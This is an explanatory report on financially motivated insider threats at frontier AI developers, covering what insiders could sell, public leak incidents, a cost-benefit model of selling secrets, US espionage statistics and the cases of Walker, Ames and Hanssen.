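# Financial motives and ways of selling secrets in insider threats at AI developers

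## What could an insider at an AI developer turn into money?

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, such as an employee or a contractor. Insider threat is the risk that such a person harms the organisation through that access, knowingly or not. Banks, armies and drug companies have long faced this risk. It is newer to frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level of their time. They hold material that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to make and that rivals and foreign governments would like to have, and some of the people who help to make it may try to sell it.

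### Theft for gain and other kinds of harm

The US government's wording on insider risk, as given in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), covers harm that a person does "wittingly or unwittingly". The paper extends the idea to AI models working inside government agencies. Among people, the wording covers both an engineer who copies training code and sells it to a competitor and one who publishes the same code by mistake. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a large accident of the second kind in March 2026, when a packaging error exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code. The code also revealed internal plans, according to *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

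Other insiders act on conscience and give documents to a journalist or regulator because they think the public should see them. Saboteurs want to do damage, and might spoil a training run or delete data without needing to copy anything.

The distinction is useful because a measure that works on one of these people may not work on another. Better tools and review by a colleague help careless employees. A complaints channel that staff trust may keep a troubled employee from going to the press. The prospect of losing a salary and company shares mostly deters people who are already thinking about money. In real cases, motives can overlap, since a resentful employee may also want to be paid. A thief and a whistleblower can also look identical to a security team, because both may have copied files they were authorized to open.

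### Weights, insights and business facts

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's restrictions and monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on protecting weights because they combine the computing power, data and methods that went into the model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models by now. A thief avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, and the computing power to run it. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a US cent for about 750 words.

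Many employees use a model every day, but few need a copy of its weights to do their work, so a developer can give staff an interface that returns the model's answers without exposing the weights. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules, distinguished employees who had or could request access to systems that process weights from those who did not. RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow, and it argued that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent.

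Weights keep their value roughly until somebody else can make an equally good model cheaply. One factor is how much computing power that takes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, reports that among language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace held, reproducing a given model would take about a third of the original computing power after one year and an eighth after two. A stolen model therefore loses value over time, though a dangerous one may remain dangerous long after better models exist.

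Algorithmic insights are the methods, design choices and know-how used to build a model. They include ways of cleaning training data, model designs, techniques for improving a model after its main training run, and tricks for running it faster. Some can be explained in a few sentences, while others take up tens of thousands of lines of code. Many more people have them than have the weights, because researchers, infrastructure engineers and other technical staff have to know a method to apply it. A single training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in its inventors' memories, so securing the code doesn't protect the other two.

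Size also offers little protection to the most important insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a workshop and interviews with 20 specialists, and found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Participants thought an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An insight can keep its value for anywhere from weeks to years, depending on whether the method stays useful and how soon another laboratory finds it independently.

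The two RAND studies differ a little on which asset is more valuable. The 2024 study called the weights the crown jewels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable strategically than any single model, because a buyer of weights gets one model, while a buyer of a method can apply it to every model it trains afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. A thief who had obtained this technique before publication could have improved every language model they went on to build. An insight is also easier to carry out of the building than a terabyte file, but it has fewer potential customers, because the buyer must have the chips, data and engineers to use it.

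Business facts, such as a release date, a score on a benchmark (a standard test of ability), an unannounced contract or last quarter's revenue, have little to do with how a model works. Each is short enough to remember, so an insider can take it without copying a file. Engineers, marketing staff and launch partners may all learn a release date, and people outside the company also learn about deals. For example, the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange, names two outside law firms and Goldman Sachs. A business fact usually loses its value on the day it is announced. Until then, if the developer's shares trade publicly, it may count as material non-public information, meaning information that the public doesn't have and that would matter to someone deciding whether to trade.

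### The public record on stolen weights

No theft of a frontier developer's weights has been publicly confirmed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that they knew of no such case as of December 2025, and nothing made public between then and early December 2026 appears to change that.

Two older leaks seem to have started with people whom the developer had trusted with a copy of its model. RAND counted at least one permanent leak, and perhaps a second, of a model that then ranked among the strongest in the world. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online after the company had begun sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. As far as anyone has reported, neither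 leaker sold the files, which were posted online for free.

The incidents of 2026 mostly concern assets other than model weights. In May a hacking group called TeamPCP took 450 code repositories from Mistral and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral confirmed a breach, linked it to a contaminated software kit and said its core systems were unaffected. Rankiteo's *Mistral AI*, a security vendor's blog post and so a weak source, puts the haul at 5 gigabytes and the asking price at $25,000, though an asking price isn't evidence that anyone paid. The haul included code for training and delivering models, which makes it a theft of algorithmic insights, and neither account mentions weights.

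*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how a group gained use of Mythos, a powerful model, in April, reportedly by guessing where it was located. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a June 2026 newsletter, attributes the access to a contractor and also lists a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging. Using a model through someone else's login is serious, but the company can stop it by closing the account, whereas it cannot recover a stolen copy of the weights. According to the OECD entry, Anthropic has also accused Chinese firms of using networks of accounts to distill Claude. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its abilities, and it requires no insider.

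The absence of public reports of stolen weights is only modest evidence that nobody has taken any. A company may not notice that its weights were copied, or may prefer not to disclose it, and an intelligence service that had the weights would have good reason to keep that secret.

### Five ways to turn a secret into money

A monetization channel is a way of turning secret information into money. Five of them cover most of the possibilities for an insider.

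| Channel | Does the insider need a buyer? | Does the secret leave the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to a state | Yes, a government or someone acting for it | Yes |
| Sale to a company | Yes, usually a competitor | Yes |
| Job or start-up built on the secret | No buyer for the secret as such, but an employer or investors | Yes, in files or in memory |
| Bet or trade | No, only someone to take the other side | No, though a moving price may hint at it |
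| Extortion | No, the victim pays | Usually, since the threat tends to rest on a copy |

Specialists worry most about sales to states. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work on AI security. They ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important. The ranking shows how concerned they were, not how many cases there have been, and several of the paper's authors work for a firm that sells security services to AI laboratories. Under US law, stealing a trade secret is economic espionage if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent. A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights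 and unpublished methods would normally qualify.

A new job is the hardest way of selling secrets to distinguish from ordinary behavior, because researchers often change employers and are entitled to take their skills with them. If part of the new salary is payment for the old employer's training recipe, there may be no separate payment for an investigator to find. The company's best evidence is often copied files, but someone can remember a short insight without copying anything.

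Betting and trading differ from the other methods because the company loses no file and the insider doesn't deal with a spy or competitor. On a prediction market, where people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, an insider can profit just from knowing a model's release date, and having its weights would not help. Extortion requires a credible threat, generally to publish or sell the secrets, as in the demand made by the Mistral hackers, who were outsiders.

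### When does selling look worthwhile?

The economist Gary Becker proposed in his 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* that offenders compare expected gains with expected losses, much as other people do when they choose a job. He wrote the offender's expected utility as p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where p is the chance of conviction, Y is the income from the crime, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is how useful a given amount of money is to the offender.

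If a person values each dollar equally, the expression shrinks to Y − p × f. A seller of secrets cannot count on the income, so replace Y with q × V, a payment V multiplied by the chance q of receiving it. Let L stand for everything the seller loses if caught: liberty, fines, salary, shares, career, and the payment too if a court would seize it. Then add m, the personal cost of betrayal, which covers guilt, fear and the strain of lying to colleagues. Selling looks worthwhile when

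q × V > p × L + m

As an example with invented numbers, a buyer offers an engineer $1 million for a training method. The engineer estimates a 50% chance of getting the money (q = 0.5) and a 20% chance of getting caught (p = 0.2), would lose the equivalent of $4 million if caught, and puts the personal cost at $200,000. The left side is $500,000 and the right side is $800,000 plus $200,000, or $1 million, so the engineer does better to refuse. The buyer would have to offer $2 million to make the two sides equal.

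With everything else the same, a small change in belief can make the sale look worthwhile, which happens once the engineer puts the chance of getting caught below 7.5 per cent. Having less to lose can also change the answer. An engineer who has already cashed in shares and is about to resign may have only $1.5 million to lose, and would then exactly break even at the original one-in-five chance of getting caught.

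Suppose the first engineer, who has $4 million at risk, could instead win $50,000 by betting on a release date, with a 95 per cent chance of collecting and a personal cost of $5,000. The bet is worth making only if the engineer thinks the chance of getting caught is below about 1 per cent. A modest win can therefore tempt a well-paid employee who thinks nobody is looking, or one who expects a mild punishment, which would make L far smaller.

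In this version, halving p has the same effect on the sum as halving L. Becker doubted that real offenders respond equally to both. People with experience of the courts commonly held that a higher chance of conviction deters more than a heavier sentence, which in Becker's model implies that offenders like risk. An employer can raise p through monitoring and L through pay that an employee forfeits on dismissal, and it can influence m by how it treats its staff.

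The inequality is a simplification. It uses the insider's own estimates of the chances, which a person who is in debt or overconfident may judge badly, so a sale that looks sensible to the seller can be a very bad decision given the true odds. Grievance can push m below zero, because an employee who feels cheated may enjoy the betrayal. Ideology can do the same, and then a person may hand over a secret for nothing. If a blackmailer or a foreign security service threatens the insider or a relative, refusing also brings a harm, C, and the condition becomes q × V + C > p × L + m. If C is large enough, the condition holds even when V is zero.

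## How often do people spy for money, and how much are they paid?

The chance of collecting a payment (q) and its size (V), two of the quantities in the condition for selling, are hard to observe in private industry because companies seldom publish what they learn about a thief. But governments have prosecuted spies in open court for decades, and the fullest record of their motives and earnings comes from the United States. In 1986 the Department of Defense set up what is now the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold secrets to the Soviet Union for almost 20 years. PERSEREC keeps a database of Americans who spied against their own country and has published four reports on it.

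### Whom the database counts

The earliest report, Wood and Wiskoff's *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (1992), drew on press reports, biographies and published case histories. Wood and Wiskoff found more than 150 possible spies and kept 117. They included people convicted of espionage, or of attempting or intending it, and people who killed themselves before a prosecution could finish. They also included people who were not prosecuted if the evidence was clear, such as spies who had defected, died or received immunity. They excluded people who had taken classified papers home with no sign that they meant to pass them on.

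The criteria for inclusion widened as the database grew. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covered 150 people. It added people who had been charged with espionage but pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, and moved almost all Second World War spies into a separate file. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covered 173 people, and *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) covered 209, whose spying began between 1947 and 2015. By 2017 the criteria also included unregistered agents of a foreign government who had gathered information for it. The 2017 report treats leaks to the press, illegal exports and economic espionage as types of spying too. Classic espionage, in which someone passes defence secrets to a foreign state, makes up about 95 per cent of the cases that began before 1990 and 78 per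 cent of those since.

### Money as a motive

The coders followed a detailed codebook and worked from public sources, without interviewing the spies. They recorded a single apparent reason for spying as the sole motive, and ranked multiple reasons as primary, secondary and tertiary. They preferred evidence from the time of the crime to what a spy said after arrest, but for some spies only the later account exists. Herbig calls the ranking a subjective judgment.

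On this basis, money was the sole or main motive for about half the people in every edition: 52 per cent in 1992, 56 per cent in 2002, 50 per cent in 2008 and 49 per cent in 2017. Although this overall share was steady, the share in individual periods varied considerably, as the 2017 figures show. "Divided loyalties" in the table means a commitment to another country or cause that the person put ahead of the United States.

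| Began spying | People | Money the sole or main motive | Divided loyalties the sole or main motive | Money among the motives at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 30 | 15 | 41 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 47 | 13 | 58 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 25 | 24 | 37 |

Money was the sole or main motive for 44 per cent of people who began spying before 1980, 63 per cent of those who began in the 1980s and 37 per cent of those who began later.

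Some of the published percentages are easy to misread. In the summary of the 2017 report, Herbig gives money's share since 1990 as 28 per cent, but that is a share of the 134 motives that coders listed for 67 people. Of those 67 people, 37 (55 per cent) spied at least partly for money. The 2008 summary gives 7 per cent as the share who spied solely for money after 1990, but that is one person among the 14 who had a single motive.

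The 2008 report drew attention because ideology appeared to have overtaken money as a motive. The Associated Press (2008) reported that among people who began spying before 1990, 77 did so solely or mainly for money and 22 for ideology or allegiance. Among the 37 who had begun since then, 10 did so for money and 17 for ideology or allegiance. Herbig cautioned that the 11 most recent of those cases, from 2000 onwards, were too few to establish a trend. By 2017 the group that began after 1990 had grown to 67 people, and money was about as common a motive as divided loyalties, with 25 cases to 24. Some of the people added had already been spying in 2007 but were not yet known. Others were included under a wider definition, which added exporters, who tend to want a profit, and leakers, who mostly don't.

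Sixty-seven people is still a small sample. If they were a random sample of all American spies since 1990, which they are not, the true share who spied mainly for money could be anywhere between about 27 and 49 per cent. The 44 per cent for the years before 1980 falls inside that range, and the 63 per cent for the 1980s is well above it. The 1980s look unusual, and the data give little reason to think that money matters less now than in the early Cold War.

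In *Cold War Spies*, Taylor and Snow (1997) compiled their own list of 139 Americans whom the government had charged with spying during the Cold War or just after it. They judged money to be the primary motive in 55.4 per cent of cases and ideology in 23.7 per cent. Money was a primary or secondary motive in 62.6 per cent. The similarity to PERSEREC's 56 per cent in 2002 is only limited corroboration, because both teams relied largely on public accounts of the same people.

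Taylor and Snow found disgruntlement to be the primary motive in 2.9 per cent of their cases, or about four people, while Herbig and Wiskoff put it at 13 per cent, or 20 people. Researchers who classify cases from newspaper reports can apparently tell that a spy wanted money, but they are much less reliable at judging whether a grudge came first.

Motives also change after the spying starts. Larry Wu-Tai Chin began helping the Chinese Communists as an idealistic student in the 1940s, then worked for the CIA for decades while he sold documents to Beijing and built a fortune in property with the proceeds. Herbig and Wiskoff count 17 people who admitted that money had replaced their original reason. Part of the reason for such changes is that intelligence services, according to Taylor and Snow, teach their officers to pay sources as early as possible, because a payment and a signed receipt create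 something like a contract. The fact that a spy took money is therefore weak evidence of why that person began.

### What the spies received

In *Espionage by the Numbers*, an article for the Defense Security Service, a Pentagon agency, Fischer tallied payments in 115 cases. The spy received nothing in 51 of them and a total of $1 million or more in four. The article is undated, but its cases run from 1945 to 1998 and Fischer mentions that PERSEREC was still updating its 1992 report, so it must come from the few years before the 2002 edition. The 2017 report has a newer table, with payment data on 172 of its 209 people.

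| Amount received | Older tally, cases from 1945 to 1998 | Newer table, began 1947–2015 | Newer table, only those who began since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51 | 94 | 34 |
| Under $1,000 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| $1,000 to $9,999 | 16 | 18 | 4 |
| $10,000 to $99,999 | 22 | 32 | 9 |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | 8 | 14 | 3 |
| $1 million or more | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 115 | 172 | 50 |

In the newer table, 94 of the spies (55 per cent) received nothing. Investigators intercepted about half of them before they could hand anything over, and another 24 acted out of ideology or loyalty to another country and did not ask for money. Among the 78 who were paid, the median payment was between $10,000 and $100,000, and 18 people received more than $100,000. Fischer notes that the six-figure sums usually arrived over a long period, so even a well-paid spy may have earned no more per year from spying than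 from a modest second job.

The four spies who made $1 million or more were Chin, Walker, Clyde Conrad (an Army sergeant in West Germany) and Aldrich Ames of the CIA. Herbig's list of these spies does not include the well-known FBI spy Robert Hanssen or anyone who began spying after 1990.

A spy could be paid little for a valuable secret. In 1978 a court heard that William Kampiles, a former CIA trainee, had sold the Soviets the manual for the KH-11, then the most advanced American reconnaissance satellite. Herbig and Wiskoff report that he got $3,000 for it.

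These amounts are rough. Most are the government's best guess, based largely on what prosecutors could prove. Some spies successfully hid what they earned, so the true totals would be higher. The researchers also did not adjust the sums for inflation, because converting a guess would compound the error. A dollar in 1965 bought about as much as $7.50 in 2015, so a spy who took $20,000 in 1965 received more in real terms than one who took $100,000 in 2015. Even in unadjusted dollars, 46 per cent of the people who began spying before 1980 received at least $10,000, compared with 24 per cent of those who began after 1990. The drop is steeper in real terms.

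The share of recent spies who received nothing is as unstable as the figures on motive. Herbig's 2008 report put it at 81 per cent for those who began after 1990, but that was 22 of the 27 people with payment data. In the 2017 table, with 50 people, it was 68 per cent.

The table also allows a crude estimate of q, the chance of getting paid. Excluding the 24 people who did not want money, 78 of the remaining 148 (53 per cent) collected something, which is close to the imaginary engineer's estimate of one in two. But 168 of the 172 spies each received less in total than the $1 million on offer. The real chance of getting paid may well be higher than 53 per cent, because the table omits spies who collected the money and escaped notice.

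The punishments are better documented. Of the 66 people who began spying after 1990 and whose sentences are on record, 63 went to prison, 28 of them for less than five years and four for life. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence contractor Northrop, was in financial trouble in the 1980s when he offered to sell radar documents for $25,000 to an undercover FBI agent he thought was a KGB officer. Taylor and Snow quote his explanation that he didn't have "the foggiest idea of how to rob a bank". He received a life sentence.

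### The atomic spies

Money played a much smaller part at the start of the nuclear age. Ideology was the main motive for 12 of the 14 spies in Wood and Wiskoff's study who began spying between 1945 and 1949, but for only nine who began in the next four decades. A dozen of the civilian spies from the 1940s had links to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

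The best-known scientists among the atomic spies fit this pattern. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled the Nazis, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb while working on the project. He later accepted some money and told his courier he did so to prove his loyalty. Theodore Hall, a physicist not long out of Harvard, volunteered because he feared what the United States might do if it alone had the bomb, as Herbig and Wiskoff recount. The FBI investigated him in the early 1950s, but its evidence came from secret Soviet cables that the government was unwilling to reveal, and he was never prosecuted.

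The wartime cases that PERSEREC moved out of its main database included most of the ideological spies. Without the 1940s, the number of ideological cases in the 1992 figures would fall from 21 of 115 to nine of about 100. The later reports therefore begin after the period in which scientists gave away atomic bomb secrets, largely without pay.

In some ways these scientists are a better comparison for AI researchers than the sailors and clerks common in the later reports. They were highly educated civilians working on a technology that governments considered decisive, and they understood what they were giving away. The comparison is weaker for their politics. The Soviet Union had admirers among educated people in many countries in the 1940s, but Taylor and Snow argue that Stalin's crimes and the Soviet repression of Eastern Europe destroyed much of that appeal. Taylor and Snow found only six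 people who had started spying for ideological reasons since 1980.

No foreign government has a comparable following among AI researchers today, but attachment to a home country is still common. Hall believed that no single power should have such a technology to itself, and a person doesn't have to be a communist to agree. A researcher who thinks that way about advanced AI might hand over a method for free, and a security team that looked only for debts and unexplained wealth would miss it.

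### Caught spies and AI researchers

All of these figures cover only people who were caught and publicly identified. Herbig and Wiskoff think that changes in prosecution policy explain most of the apparent rise and fall of American espionage. From 1954, a secret agreement let the CIA decide whether to report suspected employees to the Justice Department. Officials often preferred to ease spies out quietly because a trial might expose the secrets again. President Ford ended the agreement in 1976, and the Carter administration began to prosecute spies aggressively. Congress then passed laws on secret surveillance warrants in 1978 and on handling classified evidence in court in 1980. Prosecutors brought 11 espionage cases between 1966 and 1975, while there were 62 arrests in the 1980s.

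The chance of getting caught probably also varies with the motive. In the 2002 data, money was a motive for 87 per cent of the people whom investigators intercepted at the first attempt, and for 63 per cent of those who managed to pass information. Someone who spies for money has to find a buyer, and in the 1980s that often meant telephoning or visiting a Soviet embassy that the FBI was watching. This could greatly distort the figures. If 100 people spied for money and 100 for a cause, and investigators caught half of the first group and a quarter of the second, the public record would show 50 people who spied for money and 25 who spied for a cause. Money would then seem to motivate two-thirds of spies, when it actually motivated half.

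The bias could also run the other way, because the best-paid spies have the means and the incentive to be careful. The data can't show which effect is stronger, so the finding that money drives about half of cases is best read as describing only prosecuted cases.

The reports contain even less information about how rare spying is. According to the 2002 report, about six people a year began spying in the 1980s. The Department of Defense had issued some 4.3 million security clearances at the time, so that is roughly one or two new spies a year per million cleared people, or somewhat fewer excluding spies without clearances. Taylor and Snow put the share of people with access who ever commit treason below 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000. Both figures are minimums because they leave out spies who were never caught, and an AI developer can't infer much about its own staff from either.

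Staff at AI developers differ from the people in the database in ways that could make its figures for money too high or too low for them. Of the 150 spies in the 2002 report, 73 were in uniform, most of them enlisted, and only 26 of the 148 whose occupation was on record worked in scientific or professional jobs. Poorly paid young servicemen were the most likely to spy for cash. Wood and Wiskoff found that money was the motive for 68 per cent of military spies and 38 per cent of civilians, while ideology was the motive for 24 per cent of civilians. Their civilian group includes the atomic spies, which lowers its figure for money. But the gap remains in the 2002 report, which leaves out most of those cases and lists money among the motives of 81 per cent of military spies and 58 per cent of civilians. The reports also stop in 2015, before the recent cases of US soldiers and sailors who sold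 information to Chinese handlers.

AI researchers are much better paid than almost anyone in the database, so if they behave more like the civilians, a few thousand dollars should tempt very few of them. But their secrets, unlike a Navy code card, have commercial buyers, and the penalties for selling to a company can be much lighter than for helping an enemy state.

One case in the 2002 report resembles theirs more than most. Ronald Hoffman, a rocket scientist at the contractor Science Applications in the 1980s, helped write software that analysed rocket exhaust trails. He felt his employer had never paid him what he was worth. In 1986 he started a company on the side and sold versions of the research to several Japanese firms for more than $600,000. He was convicted of illegally exporting the technology, fined $250,000 and sentenced to two and a half years in prison. Even after the fine,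 he had made more than nearly everyone else in the database, and his sentence was among the shorter ones.

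## Why does a trusted employee start selling secrets?

Ronald Hoffman felt underpaid, but so do many people who never sell anything, and a motive recorded in a database does little to explain how someone goes from feeling underpaid to selling secrets. Three Cold War spies are documented well enough to trace that change. Official inquiries reconstructed the careers of Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI in detail, while much of what the public knows about John Walker of the Navy comes from the press and his family. Each man approached the Soviet Union himself, without being recruited, at least three years into a career with an employer that had vetted and trusted him.

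### John Walker and the failing bar

In the 1960s Walker put his savings into land outside Charleston, South Carolina, and opened a bar there. The bar left him so short of money that he drove a taxi and moved rental cars between cities, according to USNI News (2014). By 1967 he was a warrant officer in Norfolk, Virginia, at a communications centre that served the admiral in charge of the Atlantic submarines. That October, aged 30, he copied a key for decoding the next month's messages, drove to Washington and offered it for sale at the Soviet embassy. The Virginian-Pilot (2020) reports that he left with an envelope of cash and an arrangement for further payments.

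After John Walker's arrest, Barbara Walker, by then his ex-wife, said he had begun spying to rescue the business. He claimed that political disaffection also played a part, although he had joined the fiercely anti-communist John Birch Society only a few years earlier. Joe Wolfinger, who worked on the case for the FBI, agreed that Walker wanted money but thought "he was motivated by whatever was good for John Walker".

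Walker's bar may explain his first visit to the embassy, but it does not explain why he went on selling codes for the next 17 years. He brought in a Navy friend, Jerry Whitworth, and later used his own brother and son. He made at least $1 million, by an estimate in the Defense Department's espionage database. Prosecutors accused Whitworth of taking about $332,000 of the proceeds, according to *‘Faceless clerks’ the new breed of spy*, a January 1986 newspaper survey of spy cases. When Whitworth tried to stop, Walker predicted in a letter, apparently meant for his Soviet contact, that Whitworth would be back within two years because he had become used to a "big spender lifestyle". *Walkers Spy Case Defies Parallels*, another press account of the time, quotes the letter from FBI documents.

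Walker's former wife, Barbara, was the person best placed to stop him. The Washington Post's *Spy Tip Followed Tarot Cards* (1985) reports that she deliberated for about a year before she called an FBI office in Massachusetts in late 1984. Her tip led to the arrests of Walker and their son. She put his earnings at "well over $100,000", which suggests that even she did not know the full amount.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that a Navy colleague ever reported Walker. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he later joked that "K Mart protects their toothpaste better than the Navy protects their top secrets". He had a motive to blame the Navy, but the Senate's intelligence committee was nearly as harsh in 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Charges Spy Damage Total in Billions* (1986) reports that the committee called the government's security system "paralyzed" and complained that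 government agencies refused to cooperate fully with one another.

### Aldrich Ames and a $50,000 request

Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he separated from his first wife in October 1983. He agreed to pay her $12,600 in instalments and to take over $33,350 of credit card and other debts. His future second wife, Rosario Casas, moved in with him that December, and his borrowing grew. He believed that the divorce might bankrupt him. In prison he remembered owing a good deal less, and told Senator Dennis DeConcini that he had been "clearly overreacting". *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, is the fullest public account of these events.

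In April 1985 Ames left a letter at the Soviet embassy in Washington for the senior KGB officer there. He asked for $50,000, close to the amount he owed, and in exchange named two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA. The CIA thought the KGB controlled these men, so Ames regarded the information as almost worthless and the sale as a confidence trick on the KGB. He received the cash a month later.

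Ames said he had meant to stop there. But on 13 June, with no promise of further payment, he handed over documents that identified more than ten of the most important Soviet sources of the CIA and FBI. He did so partly because those sources were the people most likely to find out about him and tell the CIA. He could not otherwise explain the step to DeConcini and compared himself to a sleepwalker, though he remembered being convinced that "there was as much money as I could ever use". Some months later the KGB told him it would pay him a further $2 million. The Soviet authorities executed ten of the people he betrayed.

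Aldrich Ames received about $2.5 million for the secrets he sold. Between April 1985 and November 1993 he spent at least $1.4 million, while his take-home pay over the same period was $336,164. He still ran short. In June 1992 he wrote to his handlers that his "most immediate need" was money and complained that he had been forced to sell investments to meet his ordinary expenses.

Many of Aldrich Ames's CIA colleagues noticed warning signs. In Rome, where he served from 1986 to 1989, a supervisor recalled him as drunk about three times a week, and another officer thought his spending "blatantly excessive". A subordinate suspected that he was not reporting all his meetings with a Soviet official. She searched the office records and concluded that she was right, but told no senior manager. Back in Washington, he bought a $540,000 house in cash and drove a Jaguar on a salary of under $70,000.

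Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, explained his wealth by saying that his wife, Rosario, came from a rich Colombian family. In November 1989 a colleague who knew this was untrue reported him, and a CIA investigator soon found three large cash transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month training course. Nobody took over his work, and the agency assigned him to other leads when he returned. He had already spent a year investigating another employee whose unexplained spending turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance, which may have made Ames's story easier to believe. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá, working from very little information, reported that Rosario's relatives were well off. Investigators did not match Ames's bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat until August 1992, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994.

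The CIA had also grown used to his failings. Its Inspector General concluded that many colleagues tolerated them because they did not seem very unusual in an officer whose career had stalled. He never received an official reprimand in 31 years. His supervisors in Mexico City had recommended that he get counselling for his drinking, but they raised no objection in 1983 when a manager at headquarters requested him for a post that gave him access to the CIA's Soviet cases worldwide.

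### Robert Hanssen's three spells of spying

Investigators found no crisis that led Hanssen to start spying. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), the public summary of a classified study, he offered his services to the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, in November 1979. He had been an FBI agent for almost four years and had recently joined a counterintelligence squad in New York. The inspectors found several reasons for his spying. Hanssen had low self-esteem, wanted to prove he was cleverer than other people, had loved spy stories since boyhood, liked the money and was sure he could get away with it. The GRU paid him at least $21,000. He stopped in 1981 after his wife caught him with a Soviet message in the basement. He said he had given money to charity on a priest's advice.

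In October 1985 the FBI agent Robert Hanssen wrote to the KGB, which he chose partly because it paid better. Over the next six years it gave him at least $500,000 in cash and three diamonds. He spent some of it on his house, cars and school fees, and on a stripper for whom he bought a Mercedes. He stopped spying for the second time in December 1991.

Hanssen's third period of spying, in 1999, looks much more like how Ames and Walker started. He was close to the top of the FBI pay scale, but he had six children, school fees, card debts and several loans. His mother had given him more than $94,000 in the mid-1990s, then told him she was running out of money. He aimed to make about $100,000, which he thought would steady his finances until he retired. That August the KGB's successor paid him $50,000. In February 2001 the FBI found another $50,000 waiting for him and arrested him. In all, he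 received at least $571,000 in cash.

Hanssen showed few outward signs of needing or having extra money. He had no drinking or gambling problem, went to mass every day and did not show off. But his colleagues saw that he was careless with secrets. He told people about cases they had no reason to know about, and he broke into colleagues' computers, then told managers he was demonstrating weak security. At one point his co-workers informally tried to keep sensitive material away from him, but nobody recorded the problem in his file. In August 1990 his brother-in-law Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a dresser drawer. The supervisor dismissed the report, and the bureau had no procedure requiring him to pass it on.

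The FBI was also reluctant to believe that the spy was one of its own. It spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer before it identified Hanssen.

Hanssen told the inspectors that a serious financial disclosure requirement would have deterred him more than any other measure, and that he would never have spied if he had thought detection likely. When he decided to sell, he put his chance of getting caught close to zero. His account deserves some suspicion, though. He also claimed that he stopped in 1991 out of guilt, but the inspectors doubted it because the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time and he knew a new hunt for spies had begun.

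### Four accounts of motive

The best-known list of motives is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016) traces it to the 1988 memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States. It began as his rule of thumb and was not based on a study. Levchenko used "ego" to mean a taste for challenge and adventure, which describes Hanssen well.

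MICE is easy to remember and a useful reminder that not every spy wants cash, but it classifies people only after they have spied. Charney and Irvin note that money and ideology can both serve the ego, since a spy may value a payment as proof of importance. The Defense Department's espionage database splits ego into three narrower motives: revenge, thrills and ingratiation (the wish to please someone). Walker's son Michael said that he had spied "for the money and to please my father", which puts him in two categories. Any version would classify Walker himself under money, but thousands of sailors with failing businesses also needed money and stayed honest.

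Project Slammer interviewed 30 imprisoned spies, who agreed to hours of discussion and psychological testing. The researchers also spoke to people who had known them. The project followed a call for research from a commission that the US defence secretary set up after Walker's arrest, which had found that decisions about security clearances were often subjective. The interim report of April 1990, since declassified, describes people who thought of themselves as special and deserving, were dissatisfied with their situation and had come to see spying as the only or easiest way out. They told themselves that the crime had no real victim and that others did much the same. After a while the excitement faded and the strain grew, but they were afraid that stopping would expose them. Most had not considered espionage until they were already in a position of trust.

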